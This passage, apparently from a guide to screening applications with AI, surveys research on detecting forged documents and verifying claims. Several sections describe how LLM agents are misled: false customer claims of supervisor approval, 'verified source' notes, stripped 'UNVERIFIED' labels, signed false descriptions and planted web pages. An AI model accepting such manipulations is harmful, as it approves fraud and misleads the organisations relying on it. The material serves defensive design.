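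A separate model can check the action that the first one proposes. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) gave a second model the company's policy and the full conversation, and told it to trust only values that a software tool had returned. They tested GPT-5.4 on 24 airline requests that policy forbids, and counted a request as a success only if it behaved correctly in all four attempts.

| False statement by the customer | GPT-5.4 alone | With the second model |
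|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| A supervisor has approved this | 18 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Staff have already verified my identity | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

The second model helped in every row, but it read the same false statements as the first and sometimes accepted them. In older tests on GPT-4o and similar models, *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) also found that false premises tailored to the policy worked better than emotional pressure.

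The verified record needs even stricter protection than the conversation. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar, 2026) found that a note from a "verified source" endorsing a wrong answer reversed 45–88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. If an applicant can get a statement into the verified record, perhaps through a website for an invented employer, the "verified" label will make the screener more likely to believe it.

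### Past decisions shown as precedents

Organisations often show a screener similar past cases to make its decisions more consistent. But if a past approval rested on an unverified claim, the screener can repeat the mistake. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. They showed models 65 borderline refund, warranty and insurance requests, each with three near-identical past cases.

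Changing only the recorded decisions on the past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's approvals by 39.1 points. In a separate run, warning the model that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Telling it to ignore those decisions reduced the effect only to 29.1 points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no clear tendency to follow them.

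Precedents still influence the decision after their recorded outcomes are removed. All six Claude and GPT models were 13 to 41 points less likely to approve a new request when shown cases whose facts clearly deserved approval than when shown cases that deserved denial. In one request, the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek called this a minor inconvenience when the precedents involved flats with no water at all.

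Even accurate precedents can make a model's decisions worse. When a search tool supplied past cases with correct decisions, Opus 5.5 agreed with human reviewers 19.7 percentage points less often than it did without precedents, and Sol agreed 15.4 points less often. The researchers chose requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, so the effects should be smaller on clear cases. An employer should still leave precedents out of the decision unless its own tests show that they help.

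### Losing the "unverified" label between models

Many screeners pass an application through several models. One might extract claims, another summarise them and a third decide. A claim can be correctly labelled as unverified at first and lose that label before the decision.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested how removing a warning from a note affects the model that decides whether to approve an action, using 40 workplace actions that require authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to data. One version of the note stated that another AI had asserted the authorisation and marked that claim "UNVERIFIED". The other stated only that the action was authorised. Removing the warning raised approvals from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 6% to 98.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Some other models approved most of the actions even with the warning.

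During ordinary summarising, Hu's models dropped the warning's meaning in 10–13% of outputs, and models that compressed notes for storage dropped it in 36–90%. When a claim passed through both steps, three decision-making models approved 57–81% of the risky actions, compared with 0–5% when the warning was intact.

A better summariser kept some wording about verification 98% of the time, but two deciding models still approved 43–48% of the risky actions. The summaries often presented the authorisation as the main point and mentioned the missing verification at the end. Telling the deciding models to reject unverified claims fixed two of them, made a third worse and caused a fourth to refuse many legitimate requests. Nearly all the models were small or old, so the size of the effect may differ for current ones.

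Hu recommends storing each claim's status in a separate field that every later step can read directly. A claim table does this if its status column passes between steps unchanged and no model rewrites it in prose. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that every stored claim should link to the text that supports it. A reviewer can then see whether "worked at Norwood Foods" came from the firm or from the applicant's résumé.

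### Keeping applicants from changing the verified record

Labeling text as untrusted is not enough to stop a model from using it. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, gave models identical statements marked as trusted or untrusted. A statement pointing to the wrong action reduced the models' support for the right one about half as much when it was marked untrusted, but the effect was still clear. For factual requirements, it is safer if the deciding step reads only the verified record, not the applicant's text. The screener has to read an essay or research proposal to judge its quality, but a degree mentioned there still needs its own check.

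One model can read the applicant's messages to identify claims and choose which checks to run. An ordinary program should then control the status of each claim, as in this example for a degree:

| What happens | Status of the degree |
|---|---|
| The applicant lists it on a résumé | Unverified |
| The applicant writes that a certificate is attached, but there is no file | Unverified; tell the applicant that no file arrived |
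| A file arrives | Document received, not yet checked |
| The university confirms the award | Verified |
| The university has no record of it | Disputed; a human investigates |

*PolicyGuide* (2026), a system for keeping AI agents within company policy, uses a similar rule. A user's word never establishes a condition that the policy depends on, and a tool result overrides a conflicting claim. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into fixed checks outside the model. It distinguishes "approve only if the degree is verified," which blocks approval when information is missing, from "reject if the degree is false," which lets the application through. *NOMOS* also accepts the user's own messages as a source of facts. This makes sense for consent to a booking, but a screener shouldn't let applicants establish their own qualifications this way.

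Fixed checks can cause false rejections when they lack information. Kang and colleagues compared their second model with a fixed-code guard that received only the proposed action, not the conversation. On 26 airline tasks that required a permitted action, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded consistently on 13 without a guard, 5 with the fixed-code guard and 15 with the second model. When a screener is missing a fact, it should therefore withhold approval and request evidence rather than automatically reject the applicant.

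The verified record must also belong to the right person. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the search tool returned only the second customer, older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and the two newest models tested did so in about a fifth. When customers gave their true address, the researchers prevented this error by making the tool require a matching street address before it returned any account, and agents still completed almost as many tasks. A screener that looks up a degree by name also needs a second detail, such as a date of birth.

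## Checking documents and identity

When an organisation receives a payslip or certificate, it must check whether the document is genuine and whether it belongs to the applicant. Software can help by looking for signs of forgery in four places.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| File structure and metadata | Software, fonts or revisions that the issuer doesn't normally use | Scans and photographs, which have lost most of this information |
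| Image forensics | Pixels that someone has pasted, altered or generated | Many small edits by recent AI tools |
| Arithmetic and plausibility | Totals that don't add up, impossible dates, a number already in use | A false document whose figures are consistent |
| Agreement with other documents | Names, account numbers or amounts that conflict | A set of false documents that agree |

### File structure and metadata

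Besides the visible page, a PDF usually names the software that produced it and can hold dates, fonts and a record of later revisions. Certificates from one university tend to come from the same system, so a screener can learn what that university's files normally look like and flag one that differs.

*TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) tests this idea on two invented issuers, because real certificates contain health data that the researchers couldn't publish. The system learned each issuer's pattern from several genuine files, then examined forged versions of other files, 60 for each of six forgery techniques. One issuer signs its certificates digitally after creating the page, so all its genuine files carry a revision. A general rule against revised files would flag every one of them, so the pattern has to be specific to the issuer. Real issuers change software and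 may run several systems at once, so a test on invented issuers doesn't reliably show how often the system would raise false alarms in practice.

Honest applicants also change files. Someone who combines three payslips into one PDF, or compresses a scan to fit an upload limit, can replace the traces left by the issuer's software with those of another program. A photograph of a paper certificate never had those traces. An unusual file is therefore a reason to ask for the original download, because rejecting applicants over it would exclude some honest ones.

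### Image forensics

Image forensics looks for traces of editing in the picture itself. A forger who copies a number from one part of a document to another can leave duplicated patches and seams that software detects. AI image editors generate new pixels to match the surroundings, so they leave fewer of these traces.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AIForge-Doc*, tested existing detectors on documents forged with AI. They used two AI editors to change one number, such as a price, date or phone number, in each of 4,061 receipts and forms. The change typically covered less than 1% of the image. They then ran three detectors on 812 of the forgeries and the 812 originals. AUC measures how well a detector ranks forgeries above genuine documents, and guessing gives 0.5.

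| Detector | AUC on AI-edited documents | AUC reported by its developers on older forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| TruFor, built for images in general | 0.751 | 0.96 |
| DocTamper, built for documents | 0.563 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o, asked whether any number was altered | 0.509 | – |

GPT-4o's result is indistinguishable from guessing, and the detector built for documents did little better. TruFor's earlier test used natural photographs and older kinds of editing, so its drop could be due to the change in images, the change in editing, or both. The researchers inspected every forgery and left out the poor ones, so the results apply to convincing edits. None of the detectors had been trained on AI-edited documents. The dataset includes 3,249 forgeries set aside for training, and a detector trained on them may do much better.

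TruFor was more useful for pointing to suspicious areas than for judging the whole document. Its AUC for individual pixels was 0.916, although it outlined the altered areas only roughly. A highlight over the salary figure shows a reviewer where to look, which a single score for the page can't do. In *TGIF2*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues found a related limit in ordinary pictures. Methods that locate edits struggle when an AI tool has regenerated the entire image, while methods that recognise regenerated images can't show where the edit is.

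Simiao Ren, corresponding author on *AIForge-Doc*, works at Scam AI, which sells tools for detecting forged documents and deepfakes. Ren also co-wrote the studies of receipts and loan documents described below. The company gains if buyers conclude that people and existing tools miss forgeries. But it has released the images from the receipt study and *AIForge-Doc*, so other researchers can test those findings.

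Images from newer generators may be even harder to detect. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes another study by Ren's group, which used OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 to alter more than 3,000 receipts and forms. People identified the fakes 50.1% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. GPT-Image-2 couldn't reliably detect its own fakes either, so an organisation shouldn't assume that a model can recognise images it has made.

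Detectors are improving too. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reached 95.77% accuracy on a benchmark of GPT-Image-2 images. Finding one altered number on a real receipt is a different task from judging whether a whole image is artificial, and the detector's results on altered documents were more mixed. It averaged 78.7 across several document benchmarks, against 67.4 for the best older detector, but the older detector scored higher on one set of altered receipts, 92.1 to 81.7. *Detect Any AI Counterfeited Text Image* (2026) argues that existing datasets cover too few languages, image types and generators to train a robust detector. A buyer should therefore ask for results on the kinds of document it receives and on generators that the detector was not trained on.

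### Arithmetic and plausibility

Some forgeries look convincing but contain simple arithmetic errors. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared 935 receipts generated by OpenAI's models with 300 real ones. Five AI models judged whether each receipt was genuine. Thirty people rated how realistic the receipts looked, and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or less out of 5 as "fake". The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which a flag should multiply the odds that a receipt is fake.

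| Judge | Fakes flagged | Genuine receipts flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 35 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 1.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 7 |
| People, judging by looks | 77.0% | 12.0% | 6 |

Grok 4 caught nearly every fake because it flagged nearly every receipt. Claude missed far fewer fakes than Gemini, but the receipts Gemini flagged were more likely to be fake. The better choice between Claude and Gemini depends on what happens after a flag. Claude's extra false alarms matter little if a person quickly checks each flagged receipt, but a great deal if a flag delays somebody's insurance payment.

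The comparison with people is less fair. They spent a median of 14 seconds on each receipt, and the researchers asked them only about its appearance. If a rating of 4 had also counted as "fake", they would have caught 93.1% of the fakes and flagged 30.7% of the genuine receipts.

The best models detected generated receipts mainly by checking the arithmetic. Claude reported an addition error in 97.2% of them. For example, the prices might add up to $24.74 while the printed subtotal is $24.99, which is easy to miss at a glance. Once software has read the figures from the image, an ordinary program can add up the prices and compare the result with the subtotal. Genuine receipts can also fail this test if a fold hides an item or the software misreads a digit.

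This clue may not last, because it comes from a weakness in one image generator. Zhang and colleagues therefore recalculated the results without detections that rested on arithmetic alone. They used F1, a measure that combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are correct. Claude's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.918 and Gemini's from 0.890 to 0.840. Flagging every receipt would have scored 0.862, because three-quarters of the receipts were fake. Without arithmetic, Claude scored only slightly higher than that and Gemini scored lower, although the researchers call the best detectors "surprisingly resilient".

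Plausibility rules apply the same idea to facts about the issuer. Schmidberger, Eberhardinger and colleagues (2025) describe a system that checks scans of passports, driving licences and other papers in *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models*. They studied it with data from a German state police office. One of its rules checks that the issue date was a working day in the issuing country. Another checks that the document's number doesn't already appear in the database. The most complex rule compares the numbers and dates of all documents of the same type to check that the numbers rise over time.

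Engineers write these rules by hand. Schmidberger and colleagues trained two small LLMs to write them from plain descriptions, with 35 expert-written rules as the main examples. They then tested the models on 20 new rules, with five attempts at each. Under strict marking, the best rates of correct output were 26% for the easier rules and 30% for the harder ones. Many of the failures came from one recurring piece of code, which decides whether a rule applies to a document. When the researchers corrected this code automatically, the best rates rose to 44% and 50%.

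The researchers used small models because the sensitive data had to stay on local hardware, and larger ones would probably do better. Even a low success rate can be useful, because each rule is a short program that an expert can read and test before anyone relies on it. Schmidberger and colleagues stress that a rule violation is only a warning. For example, a genuine certificate may carry a Saturday date because the office opened that day.

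### Agreement between documents

People are surprisingly poor at noticing when an applicant's documents contradict each other. For *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) started with 47 genuine bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar records belonging to one of the researchers. Ren's group had already found that AI agents can make requested edits to real financial PDFs. In this study, agents changed the owner's identity to that of three invented applicants and left all amounts, dates and balances alone. Many of the 134 forged files contained conflicting account or taxpayer numbers, which the researchers knew about and left in.

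Three freelancers with experience in underwriting or loan processing each reviewed one applicant's files, without knowing that anyone had altered them. In 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%), they named a problem that the editing had caused. All 14 concerned conflicting numbers.

| Conflict in the file | Judgements | Named a problem caused by the editing |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts of the same file disagree | 23 | 9 (39%) |
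| The file disagrees only with another file | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| No conflict found | 31 | 0 |

The reviewers never correctly identified an edit by its appearance. They thought seven savings statements looked cropped or had inconsistent backgrounds, but the genuine statements had the same layout and shading. They called three other files suspicious because of features that were also in the originals, such as an account with a zero balance.

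A lender decides on an applicant rather than a single file, and one conflicting number may be enough to prompt a check of everything else, so the 10.6% figure doesn't mean that nine in ten forgers would get a loan. The reviewers also had little reason to be thorough. Each received a flat $25 or $30 for about 45 files, in a task advertised as taking one to three hours, or between 80 seconds and 4 minutes per file. After the review, one of them reported a labelling mistake and changed 18 judgements from "Suspicious" to "Clear". With only three reviewers, one person's habits can change the result substantially. Because every file was a forgery, the study couldn't measure how often such reviewers doubt genuine documents.

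The difference between 39% and 6% is more useful, although the two groups also contained different kinds of documents. Software can easily compare numbers across dozens of files, which is tedious for a person. It can also read parts of a file that people rarely open. In some forged payslips, the original owner's name was still in the PDF's bookmarks, and no reviewer mentioned it.

Automatic comparison will also raise false alarms, because honest applicants move house, hold several accounts and use more than one form of their name. When details conflict, the organisation should therefore ask the applicant about them, for example which account receives their salary. If the decision depends on a document, the organisation should confirm it with the issuer even when all the details agree.

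### What a flag means when most documents are genuine

A detector that sounds accurate can be wrong about half the documents it flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents are forged, and a detector catches 90% of forgeries and flags 5% of genuine documents. It flags 45 forgeries and 47 or 48 genuine documents. An organisation that rejected every flagged applicant would turn away slightly more honest people than forgers, and would still miss 5 forgeries.

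The detector's likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 5 = 18, between those of Claude and Gemini in the receipt experiment. Its results vary greatly depending on how common forgery is.

| Forged documents per 1,000 | Forgeries flagged | Genuine documents flagged | Chance that a flagged document is forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 49 or 50 | 15% |
| 50 | 45 | 47 or 48 | 49% |
| 314 | 283 | 34 | 89% |

The fraud rate in the last row comes from California's community colleges, which identified about 1.2 million applications, 31.4% of the total, as fraudulent in 2024, according to The College Investor. Few selective employers or universities will see a rate that high, because those colleges admit almost anyone and enrolment gives access to federal aid.

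Most organisations don't know their own rate of document forgery, and published trends are little help. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that digital document forgeries rose 244% in 2024. Schmidberger and colleagues cite German police statistics showing that forgery cases rose 15.9% between 2019 and 2023. The figures cover different countries, periods and kinds of forgery, and neither measures the share of applicants who forge documents. An organisation can estimate its own rate by confirming a random sample of documents with their issuers, including documents that no detector flagged.

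False alarms also add up over an application. The Portuguese funding programme that checks documents with an LLM received an average of eleven documents per application. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine documents and its errors are independent, an honest household with eleven documents has a 43% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.95¹¹). The errors would probably cluster, because one bad phone camera can spoil all eleven images. The organisation should therefore measure false alarms per applicant as well as per document.

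A second check can separate the 45 forgeries from the 47 or 48 genuine documents if it uses different evidence. Another image detector run on the same photograph may repeat the first one's mistakes.

### Identity documents and live faces

A genuine document can belong to someone other than the applicant. The man on Losowsky's video call used another person's real job history and reference. To prevent this, an organisation can ask for an official identity document and compare its photograph with the applicant's face on live video.

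In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) examined images from publicly available models, including Stable Diffusion, Flux, Qwen and Nano Banana, as a document examiner would. The models reproduced the general layout and colours of identity documents but not the physical detail, although many posts on social media claim that AI can now forge the documents themselves. Real documents have engraved portraits, fine background patterns, tiny text and inks that glitter under ordinary light. In the generated images, textures were too smooth or too regular, and small letters were often distorted.

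The two studies examined different objects, which may explain why this seems to contradict *AIForge-Doc*, where altered numbers fooled the detectors. Manufacturers design passports to be hard to reproduce, while a till receipt has no security features to copy. Vinogradov's evidence is also less precise because it is one examiner's assessment of selected examples, with no error rates and no test against a working verification service. Newer image models may do better.

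An organisation can spot a fake by its missing detail only if the image is clear enough to show that the detail is missing. Vinogradov notes that blur, compression and poor lighting hide the features that expose a fake, and that people have passed real identity checks with manipulated documents. A service that accepts any legible photograph loses most of the protection that the physical document provides. Vinogradov cites guidance from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, which suggests a short video in which the applicant tilts the document so that the hologram visibly changes. Other safeguards include a minimum image resolution and a comparison with trusted records.

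People who sell fake identity documents online may also use generative AI less than they claim. Vinogradov found metadata from ordinary image-editing software in samples from one underground seller. A basic metadata check could catch such a file, but an honest applicant who cropped a photograph might leave similar traces.

The live face match checks whether the person on camera resembles the document's photograph, so it can stop someone who has stolen a genuine document. It can't show that the document is genuine, and it fails if software accepts a generated face as a live one. Scam AI has published 847 deepfakes made with eight face-swapping tools in real use, and reports that detectors' real-world performance is more than 30 AUC points lower than their academic performance. The company sells deepfake detection, but its result is consistent with document detectors' weaker performance on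 unfamiliar forgeries. Comparing the applicant's face again at each later stage also helps expose stand-ins in interviews.

Not every decision needs all of these checks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out three levels of identity checking in its current digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4. At the first level, the organisation checks the applicant's basic details against a credible source and takes some step to link them to the applicant. The second level requires more evidence and stricter checks. At the third, the applicant attends a supervised session on site with a trained person, and the organisation records a biometric, such as a facial image or fingerprint.

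NIST wrote the guidelines for online government services, but other organisations can adapt the levels. An employer might skip identity checks in the first round, apply the second level to finalists, and reserve the third for jobs with access to large payments or dangerous materials. Even the third level only establishes who someone is, so a person who passes it may still have lied about having a degree.

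### Links between applications

Checking one application at a time works badly against stolen identities, because the name, date of birth and official number all belong to a real person. The organisation may detect the fraud only when it compares applications and finds, for example, the same bank account under dozens of names.

Fraud against US student aid shows how large such schemes can become. In October 2026, federal officials announced charges against five people in Operation Ghostbusters and said they had uncovered more than 830,000 fake student accounts, according to KFYI's *DOJ’s ‘Operation Ghostbusters’ Takes Aim At Massive Student Aid Scam* (2026). Money Talks News' *‘Operation Ghostbusters’* (2026) reported that the fraudsters used stolen identities and AI-filled applications to create the students, and that investigators think losses could reach several hundred million dollars.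 That is less than about $1,200 per account, so many accounts probably never produced a payment. When AI fills in the forms, a scheme can make money even if most of its applications fail.

In August 2025, the Education Department's student-aid office said it would flag about 300,000 applications for identity verification because patterns across applications indicated likely fraud, according to Diya TV. The department now asks high-risk applicants for government-issued identification before they can receive aid, according to The College Fix's *Secretary of Education Linda McMahon hailed as ‘anti-fraud warrior’*. Checking only these applicants spares most students the extra step, but how fair it is to those flagged depends on how many are real students and how easily they can prove it.

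Smaller schemes are harder to find by looking for patterns in a college's records. The US Justice Department described a Detroit case with more than 1,000 fake students over a decade, or roughly 100 a year. The College Investor reports on a woman who worked alone, bought credentials and completed the coursework by hand. A single college might receive only a few applications from such a person, too few to form a pattern.

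Large organisations have the opposite problem of too many chance matches, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of applications. A thousand applications make 499,500 pairs, and 80,000 make about 3.2 billion. Suppose two unrelated honest applicants have a 1 in 100,000 chance of sharing some detail. An organisation with a thousand applications should then expect about 5 innocent matches, and one with 80,000 should expect about 32,000. The larger organisation needs rarer links, or several links between the same applications, before it treats a match as suspicious.

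Some links are much weaker than others. Similar wording used to suggest a common author, but unrelated people can produce near-identical answers, like those many of Losowsky's applicants sent, by giving the same advert to the same LLM. Siblings may share an address and a laptop, and students at one school may share an internet connection. A document number that appears under two names is harder to explain innocently, although a typing error can cause it. If forty unrelated students all want their aid paid into one bank account, someone should verify their identities before any aid is paid.

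## Confirming claims with issuers, referees and the web

Even if a forged certificate passes every document check, the university's records stay the same. An applicant can edit a PDF in minutes, but to fake a reply from the registrar they would have to alter the university's database, bribe someone who works there, or get the employer to write to the wrong address. Third-party evidence (evidence made by someone other than the applicant) is therefore most useful when it reaches the screener without going through the applicant.

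Redirecting the enquiry is usually the easiest of those tricks, so an employer should check who controls the channel it uses to make the enquiry, as well as who produced the evidence.

| Route | Who controls the channel | Cost | Whom it fails to cover | How applicants corrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register, degree or payroll database | The issuer and the database operator | Often a fee, but little staff time | People with foreign, old or informal records | They use someone else's record or buy a degree from a worthless institution |
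| Digitally signed credential | The issuer, through its signing key | Very little per check | Anyone whose issuer doesn't sign | They get a genuine signature from a worthless issuer |
| Direct contact with an organiser or employer | Whoever chose the contact details | Staff time on both sides | People whose organiser has closed or doesn't reply | They supply a false address |
| Reference | The referee, and often the applicant who names them | The referee's time | People who left on bad terms or are hiding a job search | They name a friend, an invented manager or a paid endorser |
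| Web search | Anyone who can publish | Very little | People with common names or little online presence | They plant pages or buy popularity |

### Registers and databases

Public registers cover many companies and licensed professions. In the United States, the National Student Clearinghouse confirms degrees on behalf of colleges, and Equifax's service The Work Number confirms jobs from employers' payroll data. Organisations that buy background data take on legal duties towards applicants.

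A match in such a database is strong evidence that a claim is true, but a missing record is much weaker evidence that it is false. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants truthfully claim a degree and 200 claim one they don't have. If the database confirms 90% of the true claims and 0.5% of the false ones, it confirms 720 truthful applicants and 1 untruthful one, so a match has a likelihood ratio of 180. It has no match for the other 279 applicants, but 80 of them (29%) are telling the truth. They may have changed their names or studied abroad. The screener should therefore try another way to confirm the degree before it rejects anyone over a missing record.

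A match also confirms only what the database records, so payroll data can confirm a job and its dates but not the skills the job involved.

### Signed credentials

A digitally signed credential does pass through the applicant's hands, but the applicant can't change it unnoticed. The issuer has a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Only someone with the private key can make a valid signature, while anyone with the public key can check it. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview*, from the body that sets web standards, uses a university degree as its example. The process has three steps:

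1. To issue the credential, the university writes the graduate's details, degree and date into a small file. Its software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs that fingerprint with the private key. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint, so the signature no longer fits.
2. To present it, the graduate sends the file from a digital wallet, usually a phone app. If the university linked the credential to a key in that wallet, the employer can send a fresh random number for the wallet to sign. Someone who has copied only the file can't do this.
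3. To check it, the employer's software tests the signature with the university's public key. It then checks the expiry date and whether the university has revoked the credential.

The employer also has to know that the public key belongs to the university, because anyone can create a pair of keys, call themselves a university and sign a degree. Even a real issuer can sign a false claim, and W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) warns that a credential can pass its checks without its claims being true.

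AI models can treat a signature as proof of more than it shows. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, had an AI agent choose between two software packages. One publisher's description falsely stated that the rival package was no longer under development. The agent chose that publisher's package in all 72 trials, and in 69 of 72 when a valid signature accompanied the description. In half of its replies, it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, although the signature proved only who had published the package. Across thirteen other agents, the trick worked in 50.7% of decisions, ranging from none for some models to almost all for others.

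Showing the agent which publisher had written each description didn't help, and the trick again worked all 72 times. Louck and colleagues instead suggest checking whether the source has "standing", meaning that it is entitled to make claims about the subject. Removing sentences that failed this test cut the success rate on the thirteen agents from 50.7% to 10.3%.

A screener can apply the same rule. A university can vouch for its own degrees, an employer for its own jobs, and a referee for work they saw. If an employer's signed letter mentions the applicant's statistics degree, the screener should still treat the degree as unverified. The rule doesn't stop sources from lying about themselves. An invented company could still confirm an invented job there, so the hiring employer also needs its own list of recognised issuers.

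Few applicants can use this route yet. Version 2.0 of the W3C standard was finalized only in 2025, according to Dublin Core. The European Commission says the EU's planned digital identity wallets may carry education qualifications. However, the EU's cybersecurity agency reported that no such wallet was in use or certified in early 2026 (quoted in Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*). Latvia's wallet, due in December 2026, will start with identification and electronic signatures, according to the ministry VARAM. Employers can accept signed degrees as a quick option, but requiring them would exclude most graduates.

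### Contacting organisers and referees

When no database exists, someone has to ask the organisation directly, as Caltech's team does with competition organisers. That person should find the contact details independently, for example in an official register or through the organisation's main switchboard, because an email address on the résumé may belong to the applicant's friend.

An independent search can still lead to a fake employer if the applicant has built a website for it. A company register can show whether the firm existed when the applicant supposedly worked there. It also helps to ask for the dates and job title without supplying them, because a busy person may agree with any details they are given.

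References can cover things no database records, such as whether an analyst's queries worked, but they depend more than other checks on people the applicant has chosen. A referee may be a real manager who exaggerates to help a friend, or a friend pretending to have been the applicant's manager. The screener can confirm the referee's job with the employer, then ask the referee about specific work and compare the answer with what the applicant said in the interview.

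The referee and the employer may also be thinking of different people, as in Losowsky's search for an engineer, so it can help to send the referee a picture of the applicant.

### Genuine confirmation of worthless achievements

An organiser can truthfully confirm an award that means very little. The US EB-1A visa, which offers permanent residence to people of "extraordinary ability", has created a market for evidence of this kind. Applicants must meet at least three of ten criteria, such as winning awards, writing scholarly articles or belonging to a professional association. CBS News' *Demand for high-achiever visas fuels a pay-to-play industry* found people selling evidence for several of these criteria.

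In a recorded call, a seller offered to make a software engineer the fourth author of a computer science paper for $500. A conference co-sponsored by the engineering body IEEE accepted a paper with the same title. The seller denies selling authorship and says the money was a conference fee. A broker in Nigeria charged $500 to publish an article that cited the client's work.

At least seven successful visa applicants from one coaching programme had won the same business award, which immigration lawyers said was easy to get for a fee. Some participants had also set up a professional association, and membership of one counts towards the visa. The programme's owner says the programme doesn't sell or require any particular award.

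Contacting the issuer wouldn't reveal a problem with this kind of evidence, because the paper exists and lists the applicant as an author, the award organiser has a record of the prize, and the association can confirm the membership.

It isn't clear how many applicants buy evidence. Petitions rose from about 2,500 in the last quarter of 2021 to nearly 7,500 in April to June 2025, when about 67% succeeded. Political Wire's *Denials Soar for 'Extraordinary Ability' Visa Program* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report from November that approvals have "plummeted" since President Trump returned to office. Stricter policy could explain much of that fall. A lawyer who used to work at the visa agency told CBS News that the vast majority of applicants are not fraudulent. But profile-building services are still being offered, and *Extraordinary ability or extraordinary marketing?* (Chowdhury, 2026)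 reports that lawyers are warning about similar offers for the O-1, a temporary visa for people of extraordinary ability.

To judge an award's value as evidence, the screener can ask the organiser how many people entered, how many won, who judged them and whether winners paid. Even a genuine award is weak evidence if 6% of strong applicants and 5% of weak ones hold it, because its likelihood ratio is then only 1.2.

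Scoring applicants by the number of items they submit gives them a reason to buy evidence. The US visa agency partly avoids this by assessing the whole record after counting the criteria an applicant meets. In the case behind *Mishra v. Richardson* (2021), the agency accepted that an applicant met three criteria, including one for serving as a judge of a business award, but refused the visa because he hadn't shown sustained acclaim.

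### When two sources count as one

Suppose 80% of truthful applicants can get a good reference, and so can 20% of untruthful ones. One reference then has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 20 = 4. For two references, A and B, the combined ratio is

LR(A and B) = LR(A) × LR(B, given A).

If the references are independent, having the first doesn't make the second any easier to get. Both ratios are 4, so the combined ratio is 16. But if one friend controls both email addresses, anyone who gets the first reference also gets the second, so the second adds nothing and the combined ratio is still 4.

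The table starts with 800 truthful applicants and 200 untruthful ones. In the middle row, half of the untruthful applicants who get one false reference can also get a second.

| How the references are related | Combined likelihood ratio | Truthful people with both | Untruthful people with both | Chance the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16 | 512 | 8 | 98.5% |
| Partly dependent | 6.4 | 512 | 20 | 96.2% |
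| One person controls both | 4 | 640 | 40 | 94.1% |

Asking for two independent references also has a cost. Of the 640 truthful applicants who can supply one, 128 can't supply a second.

A screener can look for signs that sources are connected. *AutoVerifier* (Du, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking scientific claims that gives less weight to papers that share authors, institutions or citations. In its example, each of the four papers supporting a disputed quantum-computing paper shared at least four of that paper's six authors. For references, a screener could compare phone numbers, writing style and when websites appeared.

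The same evidence can also recur across applications. Lawyers on The Insightful Immigration Blog describe visa petitions with strikingly similar sets of memberships, awards and judging invitations. If one service assembled the whole set, the screener should count it as roughly one piece of evidence.

A second LLM isn't necessarily an independent source either. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that another model's answer comes from outside the first model but can contain the same kinds of error. Two models that read the same planted page will often reach the same wrong conclusion.

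Models can also mistake repetition for confirmation. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an experiment by Schuster and colleagues in which LLMs preferred institutional sources to individuals and social media, but the preference reversed when a less credible source repeated its claim several times. A program should therefore group connected sources before the model sees them.

### Searching the web

Some hiring tools already search the web for information about applicants. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) describes a GPT-4o agent that checks LinkedIn, GitHub, social networks and general search results. The resulting profile reflects the applicant's credibility and online presence.

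Most applicants have little written about them, so false pages are easy to plant. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed this with an article that ranked him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. He published it on his own website, which he told Scientific American doesn't get much traffic. The article took 20 minutes to write, and within a day Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Claude didn't repeat it.

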